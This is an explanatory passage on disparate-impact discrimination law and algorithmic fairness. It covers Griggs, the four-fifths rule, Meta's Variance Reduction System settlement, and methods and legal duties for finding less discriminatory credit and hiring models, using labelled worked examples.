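Thirteen Black employees sued and lost in the lower courts, which found no intent to discriminate in the new requirements. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Title VII also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", and that an employer may keep such a practice only if it is related to doing the job. Duke Power had never studied whether its requirements were related to the work. White employees hired before the diploma rule, many of them without diplomas,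 had continued to perform well and win promotions. The Court accepted that the company might have meant no harm, since it paid two-thirds of the tuition for workers who wanted to finish school, but held that good intentions did not make the tests lawful.

A hiring model resembles those tests in that it gives each applicant a score and the employer sets a cut-off.

### What a claimant has to show

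In 1989 the Supreme Court made these claims harder to win, and Congress responded with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote the doctrine into Title VII. The worker first has to show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer then has to show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does, the worker can still win by pointing to an alternative that the employer refuses to adopt, though it would meet the employer's needs with less disparity. The Supreme Court accepted a similar doctrine for housing in 2015, but since 2025 the federal government has been trying to end this kind of liability.

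The requirement to identify a particular practice could be hard to apply to a learned model, because the practice might be the whole model, one of its inputs, or the threshold. Under the 1991 Act, the court may treat a decision process as one practice if a worker shows that its parts cannot be separated for analysis. A model with thousands of interacting inputs seems to fit that description.

An employer cannot defend unequal results at one stage of a selection process by pointing to the overall results. Connecticut gave a written test to employees who wanted promotion to supervisor, and 54 percent of the Black candidates passed, compared with 80 percent of the white candidates. The state then promoted enough of the Black candidates who had passed to give Black candidates the higher promotion rate overall, 23 percent compared with 13.5 percent. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) the Supreme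 Court ruled that this was no defence, because the test had still excluded the people who failed it. The same reasoning would apply to an employer that uses a model to screen CVs and then interviews the applicants who pass.

EU directives define indirect discrimination as an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice that would put members of a protected group at a "particular disadvantage" compared with other people. The decision-maker can objectively justify the rule by showing that it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A rule is not necessary if a less harmful one would achieve the same aim, so the test includes considering alternatives. The words "would put" allow a claimant to challenge a rule before there are any statistics on its effects.

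### Measuring the disparity

The *selection rate* is the share of a group's applicants who get the favourable decision. The lender with 1,200 applicants approved 460 of 600 people in group A and 320 of 600 in group B, so the rates are 76.7 and 53.3 percent. The *impact ratio* divides a group's rate by that of the most favoured group:

P(*d* = 1 | *a* = B) / P(*d* = 1 | *a* = A) = 0.533 / 0.767 = 0.70.

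The best-known benchmark for this number is the *four-fifths rule* in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which US agencies issued for employers. The agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. The lender's ratio is below 0.80, though the Guidelines do not apply to lending. In *Griggs*, the high-school figures give a ratio of 0.35 and the test figures a ratio of 0.10.

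A gap can also arise by chance, and a *significance test* estimates how easily. If *r* is the approval rate for everyone together, here 65 percent, the usual two-sample statistic is

*z* = (*r*_A − *r*_B) / √[ *r*(1 − *r*)(1/*n*_A + 1/*n*_B) ] = 0.233 / 0.0275 ≈ 8.5.

The denominator is the *standard error*, the typical size of the gap we would expect if approval were unrelated to group. The lender's gap is 8.5 times as large. In 1977 the Supreme Court suggested that a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" makes chance a doubtful explanation, and many courts and experts use a *z* of about 2 as a rough threshold.

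Many models would give the same 1,200 people the same answers every time, so chance plays no part in those decisions. The test is still useful for judging whether a similar gap would probably appear among other applicants like these.

### When the ratio and the test disagree

The impact ratio depends only on the two rates, while *z* also grows with the square root of the number of applicants, so one can indicate a disparity when the other does not.

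| Applicants in each group | Selection rates | Impact ratio | *z* |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 50% and 30% | 0.60 | 0.9 |
| 30 | 76.7% and 53.3% | 0.70 | 1.9 |
| 600 | 76.7% and 53.3% | 0.70 | 8.5 |
| 100,000 | 50% and 49% | 0.98 | 4.5 |

In the first row, a small firm has hired five men and three women. If it had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the ratio would have been 1.00 instead of 0.60, so the ratio is weak evidence. In the last row, the gap is almost certainly not due to chance, but it is only one percentage point.

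Under the Guidelines, a smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small. This leaves a lot to judgment. Cascio and Aguinis (2001), in *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, list the four-fifths rule and significance testing among the issues to consider in any revision, but the 1978 text was still in force in June 2026. Learned models make these cases more common. When a firm scores a million people, almost every difference is statistically significant, but its smallest groups may still be too small to give a stable ratio.

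The ratio also depends on how selective the decision is. If a lender approves 98 percent of one group and 90 percent of another, the ratio is 0.92, which is above four-fifths, yet members of the second group are five times as likely to be refused. If an employer hires 2 percent of one group and 1 percent of another, the ratio is 0.50, although the rates differ by only one percentage point. A single impact ratio for a vendor's model is therefore of little use to customers unless they apply the vendor's threshold to similar applicants.

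### Why European courts set no threshold

European courts have assessed statistical disparities case by case. Britain once required employees to work for an employer for two years before they could claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4 percent of men and 68.9 percent of women met that condition, an impact ratio of 0.89. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice thought these figures did not on their face show a considerable disparity, but added that a smaller disparity could be enough if it persisted for a long time. The House of Lords later accepted that the disparity had persisted, but found the rule justified. In a 2015 case about electricity meters in a mostly Roma district of a Bulgarian town, the Court of Justice said that a "particular disadvantage" need not be especially serious or obvious.

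*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) concludes that this case law is incompatible with most existing work on automated fairness. Judges decide in context which people to compare and how large a disparity matters, and a threshold written into software would take those decisions away from them. But without a common measure, judges would have to interpret whatever statistics each side chose to present. The paper therefore proposes that everyone start from the same one, *conditional demographic disparity*, and that courts decide what it means in each case.

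The measure compares a group's share of the people refused with its share of the people approved, among applicants who are alike in some relevant way. For applicants in category *i*,

*D*ᵢ = P(*a* = B | *d* = 0, *i*) − P(*a* = B | *d* = 1, *i*).

A positive value means that group B makes up more of the refused than of the approved. One way to get a single figure is to average the categories, weighted by size. Suppose the lender divides its applicants by income, with these invented results:

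| | A approved | B approved | B's share of refused | B's share of approved | Gap in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Everyone | 460 of 600 | 320 of 600 | 67% | 41% | 26 |
| Higher income | 340 of 400 | 160 of 200 | 40% | 32% | 8 |
| Lower income | 120 of 200 | 160 of 400 | 75% | 57% | 18 |

Each income category contains 600 people, so the average gap within categories is 13 points, half the original gap. The other half is associated with a larger share of group B having lower incomes.

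Whether the lender may set that half aside is a legal and moral question. Income is relevant to repayment, but if discrimination has held down group B's pay, comparing only people with the same income hides some of the injustice. If the lender also divided applicants by postcode, most of the remaining gap might disappear. Wachter and her co-authors would use the measure to organise the argument and let the court decide which comparisons are legitimate.

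Group size also affects this measure. If group B had 60 applicants instead of 600 and the approval rates stayed the same, the impact ratio would still be 0.70, but the overall gap would fall from 26 points to 10. A fixed limit on conditional demographic disparity would therefore treat small minorities and large ones differently.

### Demographic parity

Computer scientists often turn the concern with unequal results into a constraint called *demographic parity*, which requires

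P(*d* = 1 | *a* = A) = P(*d* = 1 | *a* = B),

or, in looser versions, that the two rates differ by no more than some small amount. The four-fifths rule resembles a loose version, with the ratio of the rates kept at 0.80 or more.

Neither American nor EU discrimination law demands demographic parity as such. A disparity opens an inquiry, and the decision-maker can still justify it. Title VII expressly provides that employers need not give any group preferential treatment because of a workforce imbalance, and Burger wrote in *Griggs* that Congress had not meant to guarantee anyone a job regardless of qualifications. When the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in housing, it warned that such claims must not push developers into racial quotas. A model with a ratio of 0.50 may therefore be lawful if it predicts something the job requires and nobody can find a better alternative. A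 ratio of 0.85 does not guarantee that a model is lawful.

A developer who treats the ratio as the goal can also reach it in ways that help nobody. The lender could get to 0.80 by approving 48 more people from group B or by refusing 60 more from group A. The second option, which philosophers call *levelling down*, would lower group A's approval rate to 66.7 percent without changing the outcome for anyone in group B. Approving more people from group B raises a different problem, because using a separate threshold for one group may be direct discrimination.

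### The limits that Meta accepted

A prominent settlement between the US Justice Department and Meta set numeric limits on a model's results. According to the department's *Settlement Agreement*, a senior US housing official filed a complaint in August 2018 about housing adverts on Meta's platform Facebook. The department sued in June 2022, in its first case about algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act, and the two sides settled immediately.

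An advertiser on Facebook chooses a target audience, and Meta's models predict which of those people will respond. Their predictions determine who sees the advert. The Justice Department alleged that the models relied partly on protected characteristics and skewed the audience by sex and race. AJJCS's *Meta (formerly Facebook) Settles Fair Housing Complaint with DOJ* (2022) reports that the suit alleged both disparate treatment and disparate impact. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System. The case was settled, so no court decided whether the law required any of the limits Meta accepted.

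The "variance" in the name is a distance between two audiences. For each group *g*, let *e* be its share of the eligible audience, counting people who see more adverts more heavily, and *q* its share of the times this advert actually appeared on someone's screen (its *impressions*). Then

variance = ½ · Σ | *e*_g − *q*_g |.

If the eligible audience is half men and half women and 40 percent of impressions go to men, the variance is 10 percent, because moving a tenth of all impressions from women to men would make the split even. The agreement mostly set its limits at 10 and 5 percent.

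A 10 percent limit on variance still allows large disparities. In that example, men receive 0.8 times their eligible share and women 1.2 times theirs, which gives an impact ratio of 0.67, below the four-fifths threshold. A variance of 5 percent would give 0.82. The limit is even looser for a small group. If one racial group made up a tenth of the eligible audience and never saw the advert, the variance could still be only 10 percent.

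Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Meta's technical account, explain how the system corrects the audience. Whenever someone is about to see an advert, the candidates compete in an automatic auction on

advertiser's bid × multiplier + quality score.

The system measures which groups a housing advert has under-reached so far. Two learned controllers, one for sex and one for race, then each output whether to raise the bid multiplier for the current user. If their outputs differ, the multiplier stays at 1. Another version of the system also lowers bids, so that an over-reached group sees the advert less often.

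Both controllers receive a numerical summary of the user's past behaviour, but not the user's sex or race. Training rewards them when impressions go to a group that the advert has under-reached, so they have to learn which behaviour goes with which group. Proxies usually carry a disparity into a model that is not given the protected trait, but here they help to reduce one. Meta still needs group totals to measure the variance. It uses the sex people state on their profiles and estimates race from surname and postcode, then adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy.

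In a two-week trial, the version that could both raise and lower bids cut the share of housing adverts above 10 percent variance by 76 percent for sex and 54 percent for race.

### Whether Meta met the targets

The agreement set a minimum share of housing adverts that had to stay within each limit, and the targets rose during 2023. The table gives the figures for adverts with more than 1,000 impressions, from the first and fifth reports by Guidehouse, the consultancy that checked compliance.

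| Limit on variance | First target | Result in first report | Final target | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met its targets in all five reports that Guidehouse issued between June 2023 and October 2024. In the last, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), Guidehouse recalculated every figure and matched Meta's results, but it worked from totals that Meta supplied. It also found, in tests on artificial data, that the results were sensitive to how certain a race estimate had to be before Meta counted it. Guidehouse considered Meta's cut-off of 50 percent reasonable and in line with common practice.

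Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system from outside by running 36 pairs of identical adverts and declaring one in each pair to be a housing advert, so that the system would apply to it. (None was really about housing, because Meta can reject undeclared housing adverts.) In the 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10 percent for every advert without the system and below 10 percent for every advert with it. The gaps for sex were mostly small even without the system. Imana and colleagues could not see the eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average audience of the adverts that ran under the system. This biases the comparison in the system's favour, though the drop for race is still large and consistent.

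Adverts under the system also reached 9.8 percent fewer people on average, and reaching each thousand people cost 12 percent more. One advert was for a hair product, which Meta's models would otherwise show disproportionately to Black women. For that advert, four of six pairs showed levelling down, meaning that both groups in the comparison saw it less. Imana and colleagues found that splitting an advert's budget instead reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system did, so equal delivery did not require these losses.

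Part of the problem is that the settlement counted impressions instead of people, so an advert that 100 men saw once each and one woman saw 100 times would count as perfectly balanced. It also gave an advert with a thousand impressions the same weight as one with a million. The 81 percent target for race allowed Meta to leave 19 percent of adverts uncorrected. Using about 33,000 political adverts as a stand-in, Imana and colleagues calculated that choosing the largest adverts would exempt 79 percent of all impressions. They did not find that Meta had done this, but the published totals would not show it if it had.

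### After the agreement

In October 2023, Meta also voluntarily extended the system to US adverts for jobs and credit (Austin, 2023, *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*). No court set targets for these adverts. When Imana and colleagues declared their hair-product advert to be about housing, 43 to 44 percent of its impressions went to Black users. When they declared it to be about jobs or credit, the share was 55 to 60 percent, close to the 60 to 65 percent with no declaration. The test covered only one advert and three audiences, but it suggests that the voluntary version was much weaker than the one with legal targets.

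The court's oversight ended on 27 June 2026. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have said publicly whether the system is still running. As of mid-July, the latest update on Meta's page about the system was from December 2023. The Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc*, was last updated in January 2025. The latest compliance report it lists is a December 2024 revision of the fifth report, so it is also unclear how Meta performed in the final year and a half of oversight.

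Meta still required advertisers to declare housing adverts in July 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks companies' terms of service. That declaration used to switch the system on. It also limits how advertisers can target people by sex and age, according to Meta's instructions to developers, so Meta would have reason to keep the requirement even if it had switched the system off.

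## Justification and the search for a less discriminatory model

Meta accepted numeric limits to settle a lawsuit, but a decision-maker that fights a claim of indirect discrimination may be able to justify its unequal results. With a learned model, much of the argument is about what the model should predict, how accurately it should do so, and how much accuracy its owner should give up to reduce the disparity.

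### What counts as a good enough reason

US lawyers call the justification *business necessity*. Its wording varies by field, and Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, compare the versions. Employers have to meet Title VII's job-related standard. A housing provider's practice has to be necessary for a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest, while a lender's has to meet "a legitimate business need". (The Justice Department now favours a looser reading of "necessity".)

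The European test is *proportionality*. Under Britain's Equality Act, the rule must be "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". After considering the aim, the means and the alternatives, a court may weigh the harm against the aim, so a rule can fail even if nothing else would work as well. In the Bulgarian case about electricity meters, the company had mounted the meters six or seven metres up to stop tampering. The Court of Justice said that even if no other method worked, the national court had to consider whether the harm to residents was disproportionate to the aim. In *Homer* (2012), the UK Supreme Court took a similar view of an employer's requirement for a law degree, which an employee close to retirement had no time to finish. American courts generally don't weigh the harm against the aim as a separate step.

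A model that predicts nothing relevant fails both tests, much as Duke Power's diploma rule did. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), a law firm's report on an online lending company, says that a credit model often counts as serving a valid need if it predicts default with some minimum accuracy. But the firm adds that the law on which interests count is unsettled, and it quotes a federal housing regulator's warning about factors that improve prediction "only marginally". Accurate prediction is also a poor defence if the model predicts the wrong outcome.

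### A health model that predicted cost

American hospitals and insurers use software to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product at a large teaching hospital. They had the product's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, along with the patients' medical records and costs. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored in the top 3 percent. Race was not an input to the model.

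The researchers compared Black and white patients who had the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same help.

As designed, the model predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year (its target, *y*), and patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs, whatever their race. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had less access to care. Their scores therefore understated how sick they were.

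Obermeyer and his co-authors then fitted new models to the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the top 3 percent in the model that predicted cost, and 26.7 percent in the model that predicted active chronic conditions. No retrained model achieved the study's better-known rise from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. That rise comes from calculating what would happen if the hospital kept replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin.

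Whether accuracy justifies such a model depends on the company's or institution's aim. A hospital that wants to help its sickest patients can't defend the cost model by showing that it predicts cost accurately. An insurer that wants to reduce spending has a stronger argument, though a court might ask whether that aim is enough. Black and colleagues want courts to make a company justify its definition of good performance, because otherwise it could choose one that rules out every alternative. They also discuss models for choosing which tax returns to audit. Predicting how much money an audit would recover, instead of whether someone had underpaid, reduced disparities without any new data.

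### Equally accurate models with different results

Even when everyone agrees on what to predict, there are usually many models that predict it about equally well but disagree about particular people. This is called *model multiplicity*. Developers routinely produce such models by changing the inputs, the settings or the random numbers that start the training. If the disagreements fall unevenly across groups, some of the models produce larger disparities than others.

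Suppose the lender with 1,200 applicants trains a second model.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right decisions | 924 | 924 |
| Approved | 780 | 780 |
| Defaults among those approved | 108 | 108 |
| Approved from group A | 460 | 430 |
| Approved from group B | 320 | 350 |
| Impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Would repay but refused, group A | 56 | 86 |
| Would repay but refused, group B | 112 | 82 |

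If a repaid loan earns $1,000 and a default loses $4,000, the lender makes $240,000 with either model, so it would struggle to show that it needs the first.

Both models refuse 168 people who would have repaid, but the second refuses 30 more from group A and 30 fewer from group B. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), which develops a statistical test for whether a better model exists, counts an alternative as better only if it is at least as accurate for each group separately. The second model fails that condition because its right decisions in group A fall from 508 to 478. US law doesn't generally impose the condition, since the legal test is whether the alternative serves the business as well with less disparity. The stricter definition protects the 30 people in group A, but it treats the first model's mistakes as the proper starting point,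 even though nobody in group A had a right to that model.

A developer can shift mistakes around only so far. A perfect model would approve the 480 people in group A and the 360 in group B who would repay, giving an impact ratio of 0.75, which is below four-fifths. To equalise the rates, the lender would have to misclassify at least 120 people, by refusing good borrowers in A or approving bad ones in B. A model that classifies 1,080 or fewer people correctly could in principle have no disparity and lose no accuracy.

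Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, prove a general version of this result. They conclude that a firm can't defend a disparity just by saying that the groups' repayment rates differ, because the forced trade-off begins only at levels of accuracy that real models seldom reach. The proof assumes, however, that someone already knows who will repay, so it doesn't show that a lender could build a less discriminatory model.

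### Building the search into training

A developer can write the search as an optimisation problem. With *r* for a group's approval rate and *c* for the largest gap the lender will accept, the task is to choose the *f* that minimises

(1/n) · Σ J( f(xᵢ), yᵢ ), subject to *r*_A − *r*_B ≤ *c*.

The legal question is closer to the reverse problem of making the gap as small as possible without letting the error rise more than some tolerance above the existing model's. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the very best answer is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. But they also prove that a firm with full information could get as close to the best answer as it liked in reasonable time. So if the law ignores trivial improvements, the difficulty of the calculation is a weak excuse for not finding a less discriminatory model.

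Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026), in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, describe three places where a developer can intervene: the data, the training, and the finished model's output.

A simple way to change the data is to give some records more weight than others. If the lender's records resemble its 1,200 applicants, it could weight each repaid loan in group A by 0.875 and each default by 1.5, and use 1.17 and 0.75 for group B. In the weighted records, 70 percent of each group repays, so the model no longer learns from them that group B is riskier. This method is easy to use with any training program, but it trains the model on repayment rates that the lender knows are false, and it doesn't guarantee any particular gap between the groups.

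After training, the developer can also change the threshold without changing the model. Lowering it for everyone usually brings the impact ratio closer to 1 but leads to more defaults. Setting a separate threshold for each group would control the gap much more precisely, but it would explicitly use the protected characteristic.

The *reductions approach*, which Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues published in 2018, intervenes during training. It puts a price, λ, on disparity, and looks for the model that minimises

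error + λ · (*r*_A − *r*_B − *c*).

Suppose the lender sets *c* at 10 percentage points. A simplified version runs as follows.

1. Start with λ = 0 and fit an ordinary model. The lender gets its first model, with a gap of 23.3 points, which is 13.3 above the cap.
2. Raise the price in proportion to the excess. With a step size of 1, λ becomes 0.133.
3. Turn the price into a charge for each approval. Because each group is half of the applicants, approving someone from group A now costs 2 × 0.133 = 0.27 of a mistake, and approving someone from group B earns a credit of 0.27.
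4. Convert the charges into weights. A person in group A who repaid now counts as 0.73 of a case and one who defaulted as 1.27. In group B the weights are the other way round.
5. Fit an ordinary model to the weighted records and measure the gap again. Raise λ if the gap is above the cap and lower it if the gap is below.
6. After many rounds, keep the whole collection of models and choose among them at random for each applicant, which keeps the average gap close to the cap.

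The name comes from step 4, which reduces a constrained problem to a series of ordinary ones that any training program can handle. The random choice in step 6 is awkward for a lender because two identical applicants could get different answers. A variant avoids this by trying a range of fixed penalties and keeping the best single model.

The finished model doesn't need group membership as an input. But if its other inputs reveal group membership, training will have made it lower scores for traits associated with group A and raise them for traits associated with group B. It then reduces the disparity through proxies, as Meta's controllers did, and whether the law allows this is a separate question.

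Troxell and colleagues object that methods like this, which penalise disparity during training, don't guarantee that the finished model will respect the cap. They add a final step that moves the model's predictions to the nearest set within the cap, and train the rest of the model with that step in place. When applications arrive a few at a time, equalising every small batch makes no sense, so their algorithm lets a batch exceed the cap and penalises disparity more heavily in later ones. The average gap then settles at or below the cap. However, the method controls average scores, and equal average scores don't guarantee equal approval rates. It also requires each applicant's group at the time of decision, so a lender blind to group membership can't use it.

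### How long to keep looking

A simpler method is to train many models in the ordinary way and pick the one with the smallest gap among those that are accurate enough. Sceptics in the financial industry complain that nobody has said when the search may stop, since the next model might always be better.

*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) offers a rule for when a firm may stop searching. Let *u* be the smallest gap found so far and *p* an upper limit on the chance that the next model will beat it. The gap can't fall below zero, so the next model will reduce it by at most *p* · *u* on average. If the smallest gap is 13 points and *p* is 2 percent, the average reduction is at most 0.26 points. The firm may stop when this figure is too small to justify the cost of another model. It can show the calculation to a court,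 which can work out from the stopping point how much the firm was willing to pay for a smaller gap.

They tried this on public data about lending, employment and mortgages, training about 4 million models in all. Disparity often varied by about 20 percentage points across models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5. After about 60 models, each additional one reduced disparity by only hundredths of a percentage point on average, and in several cases ten models were enough. The computing cost about $165 in total. But each model learned from at most 3,000 records, and commercial lenders may have millions. More data usually makes retrained models more alike, so a real lender would probably find less variation and pay more for the search.

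Laufer and colleagues ran a similar experiment, choosing the model with the smallest gap between groups from up to 100 models and then testing it on a new set of people. In a dataset on income, the method reduced the gap by 4.5 percentage points for one kind of model and by about 1 point for another, which also became slightly more useful. In a much smaller dataset on German borrowers, where the gap was already tiny, they found no reliable improvement.

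Even where the search worked, it often missed the least disparate candidate. For one kind of model in the income data, the chosen model was the least disparate on new people only 37 percent of the time. A firm that searches in good faith will therefore often reject a model that later proves less disparate. Penalising firms for this, as some scholars have suggested, would punish those that searched.

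### What American lenders actually do

For decades, US banks have tested their credit models for discrimination, mostly in secret. In *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how this testing works. They recruited interviewees partly through their own contacts and did not speak to anyone from a smaller lender, so their findings describe large and relatively well-organised firms.

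Every institution the researchers heard about that was subject to fair lending law had a team to check its models for discrimination. The team typically sorts models by risk and reviews their inputs, sometimes using red, yellow and green lists. For the riskiest models, it then compares results across groups, usually with race estimated from surname and address. If it finds a disparity, it looks for a less discriminatory alternative.

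The search for a less discriminatory model is often crude. Most of those interviewed said they mainly remove one input at a time and retrain. That can work on a short scorecard, but in a model with hundreds of overlapping inputs, the others make up for the one removed. Several engineers said the method no longer works. A few firms instead build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest of those that perform within 1 or 2 percent of the best.

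Other firms accept no loss of accuracy. One vendor recalled modellers who considered a change of 0.000001 in a measure of accuracy meaningful. Another pointed out that the same firms may let a model deteriorate by 2.5 or 5 percent before retraining it. It is hard to see why firms that tolerate such a loss when the economy causes it should refuse it when accepting it would reduce a disparity. Business executives usually make the final decision, and they can reject the team's advice and accept the legal risk.

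Fear of direct discrimination also hinders the search for less discriminatory models. Many lenders keep racial data from the people who build their models, and some don't let them see the test results either. One engineer described colleagues who were told to change a model but not what was wrong with it. Another institution lets its developers use a tool that estimates disparity, but limits how often they can use it, in case they work out applicants' race from the estimates.

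Regulators' inspections did more than lawsuits to prompt this practice. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Highlights Fair Lending Risks in Advanced Credit Scoring Models* (2025) reports that federal examiners found credit card models contributing to disparities for Black applicants and told the lenders to search for alternatives. One lawyer told the researchers that the firm wouldn't do the review without the legal risk. The practice may now decline, because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from Regulation B after the interviews.

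### Upstart and the price of accuracy

The most complete public account of a search for a less discriminatory version of a real credit model concerns Upstart, a company whose software assesses applicants for partner banks and investors. In 2020 a campaign group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, reported that Upstart charged graduates of some historically Black and Hispanic-serving institutions more than similar applicants from elsewhere. Upstart disputed this but agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its model. Before testing began, Upstart stopped grouping universities by their students' average admission test scores.

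The monitor found no evidence that individual inputs were close proxies for race. But it found that Black applicants' approval rate was less than 90 percent of white applicants', its threshold for seeking alternatives. It searched for them by trying many combinations of Upstart's existing inputs and adjusting the model's settings.

Two of the candidate models illustrate the problem. The monitor measured performance with an error score that Upstart had chosen, on which higher is worse. Model 2 narrowed the racial gap but scored 4.8 points higher than the existing model. Model 4 narrowed the gap further, bringing every group's impact ratio to 0.90 or more, but scored 15.3 points higher than the existing model. The monitor estimated that the number of applicants accepting loans would rise by 3.7 percent with Model 2 and 10.5 percent with Model 4, which would bring Upstart more fees. But its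 partners' expected profit would fall by 3.6 percent with Model 2 and 12.2 percent with Model 4. The monitor based these estimates on the assumption that the existing model measures everyone's risk correctly, which it knew to be untrue.

The monitor considered Model 2's performance close enough to the existing model's. A model's performance varies from one set of borrowers to another, and the monitor calculated that the existing model's score could easily vary by 10 points. It argued that an alternative within that range might well do as good a job. Upstart replied that the two models should be compared directly, on the same borrowers.

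Upstart has a point about the statistics. When two models are tested on the same people, chance affects their scores in mostly the same way, so a small difference between them can be real even if each score is uncertain. The monitor's better argument was that a real difference may still be too small to matter. When it trained a pair of simplified models on older loans, the fairer one was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same period but only 0.4 points worse on later ones. The monitor advised caution about this test because it had used some of the later data to choose the fairer model's inputs. Model 2 was also as good as the existing model at identifying who would default. It was worse at predicting who would repay early, which matters to investors but doesn't put borrowers at risk.

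Upstart and the monitor never resolved their disagreement. Upstart replaced its model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor never formally recommended Model 2. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), the final report, records that Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations but not this one. Upstart offered its own method of finding alternatives, which the monitor did not validate. The monitor accepted that a court might side with Upstart.

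It also explained that the point matters because developers chose the existing model for doing best on a particular measure, so almost any alternative will do at least slightly worse on that measure. A firm that insists on exact equality can search extensively and still rarely change its model. The monitor's most practical suggestion was to look at how large a drop in performance the firm tolerates elsewhere, for example before it rebuilds an ageing model. That test doesn't require a court to choose a number, and it would expose the double standard that some of the vendors complained about.

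### Should firms have a duty to search?

Black and colleagues argued in 2024 that it makes little sense to expect claimants to produce the less discriminatory alternative to a learned model. If equally accurate models with smaller disparities almost always exist, a firm can't call its own model necessary without looking for one. The firm already has the data and trains many versions anyway, while a rejected applicant lacks both the data and the computers. The Upstart monitor needed most of two years to find alternatives, even with the company's cooperation.

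They would therefore require a firm to show, as part of its defence, that it made a reasonable search for a less discriminatory model. The claimant could still win by finding one the firm had missed. How much searching is reasonable would depend on the firm's resources, the state of research and the size of the disparity. At a minimum, a firm should take any step that pays for itself, such as collecting an extra input that improves accuracy enough to cover its cost.

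The legal objection is that the Civil Rights Act of 1991 puts the burden of showing an alternative on the worker. When the US housing department gave claimants the same burden in 2013, it said this avoided making either side prove a negative. Black and colleagues reply that courts have sometimes made alternatives part of the employer's case too. In *Robinson v. Lorillard*, soon after *Griggs*, a federal appeals court held that a practice is not necessary if an acceptable alternative would work as well with less racial impact, and another took a similar approach in 2006. The 1978 Guidelines also call for employers to look for alternatives when they validate a test. The duty is therefore a plausible reading of the law, but not an established one. A duty to make a reasonable search would also require less than proof that no alternative exists.

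Equally accurate alternatives may be rarer, or less valuable, than the argument assumes. Black and colleagues concede that large reductions are not guaranteed. The Upstart monitor wrote that in its experience some loss of accuracy is common, and the German data yielded nothing reliable. But a duty to search doesn't require a firm to find an alternative, and a firm that searches properly and finds none has a better defence than it had before.

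In *Modernizing Fair Lending*, Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2024) object to the aim of the search because they think fair lending law concentrates too much on approval rates and prices and too little on how well a model identifies good borrowers in each group. The lender's first model classifies 85 percent of group A correctly but only 69 percent of group B. If the lender also approved 30 randomly chosen applicants from those the model refused in group B, the impact ratio would rise to 0.76, but about 18 of the 30 would default. Better data on group B might help more of its members than redistributing the model's existing errors. This is a good reason to check accuracy by group during the search and to treat buying better data as part of it.

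Laufer and colleagues point out that by the time a case reaches court, the claimant may know who applied after the firm launched its model. With that hindsight, the claimant can almost always construct a rule that looks better than the firm's model. For example, a rule could approve exactly those people in the firm's old records who repaid, and everyone who applied after the launch. It would have perfect accuracy on the old records and no disparity among the new applicants, but it would be useless to a lender. No numerical test on existing data can reliably separate such a rule from a real alternative, because a very flexible model may also have memorised its data. They conclude that a court has to judge how a model could reasonably be expected to perform on new people.

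They also distinguish between blaming a firm and correcting its model. Suppose two models looked the same before launch, and it became clear that one was fairer only after more people had applied. It seems unfair to hold the firm liable for choosing the less fair model, but there is no reason to let the firm keep using it.

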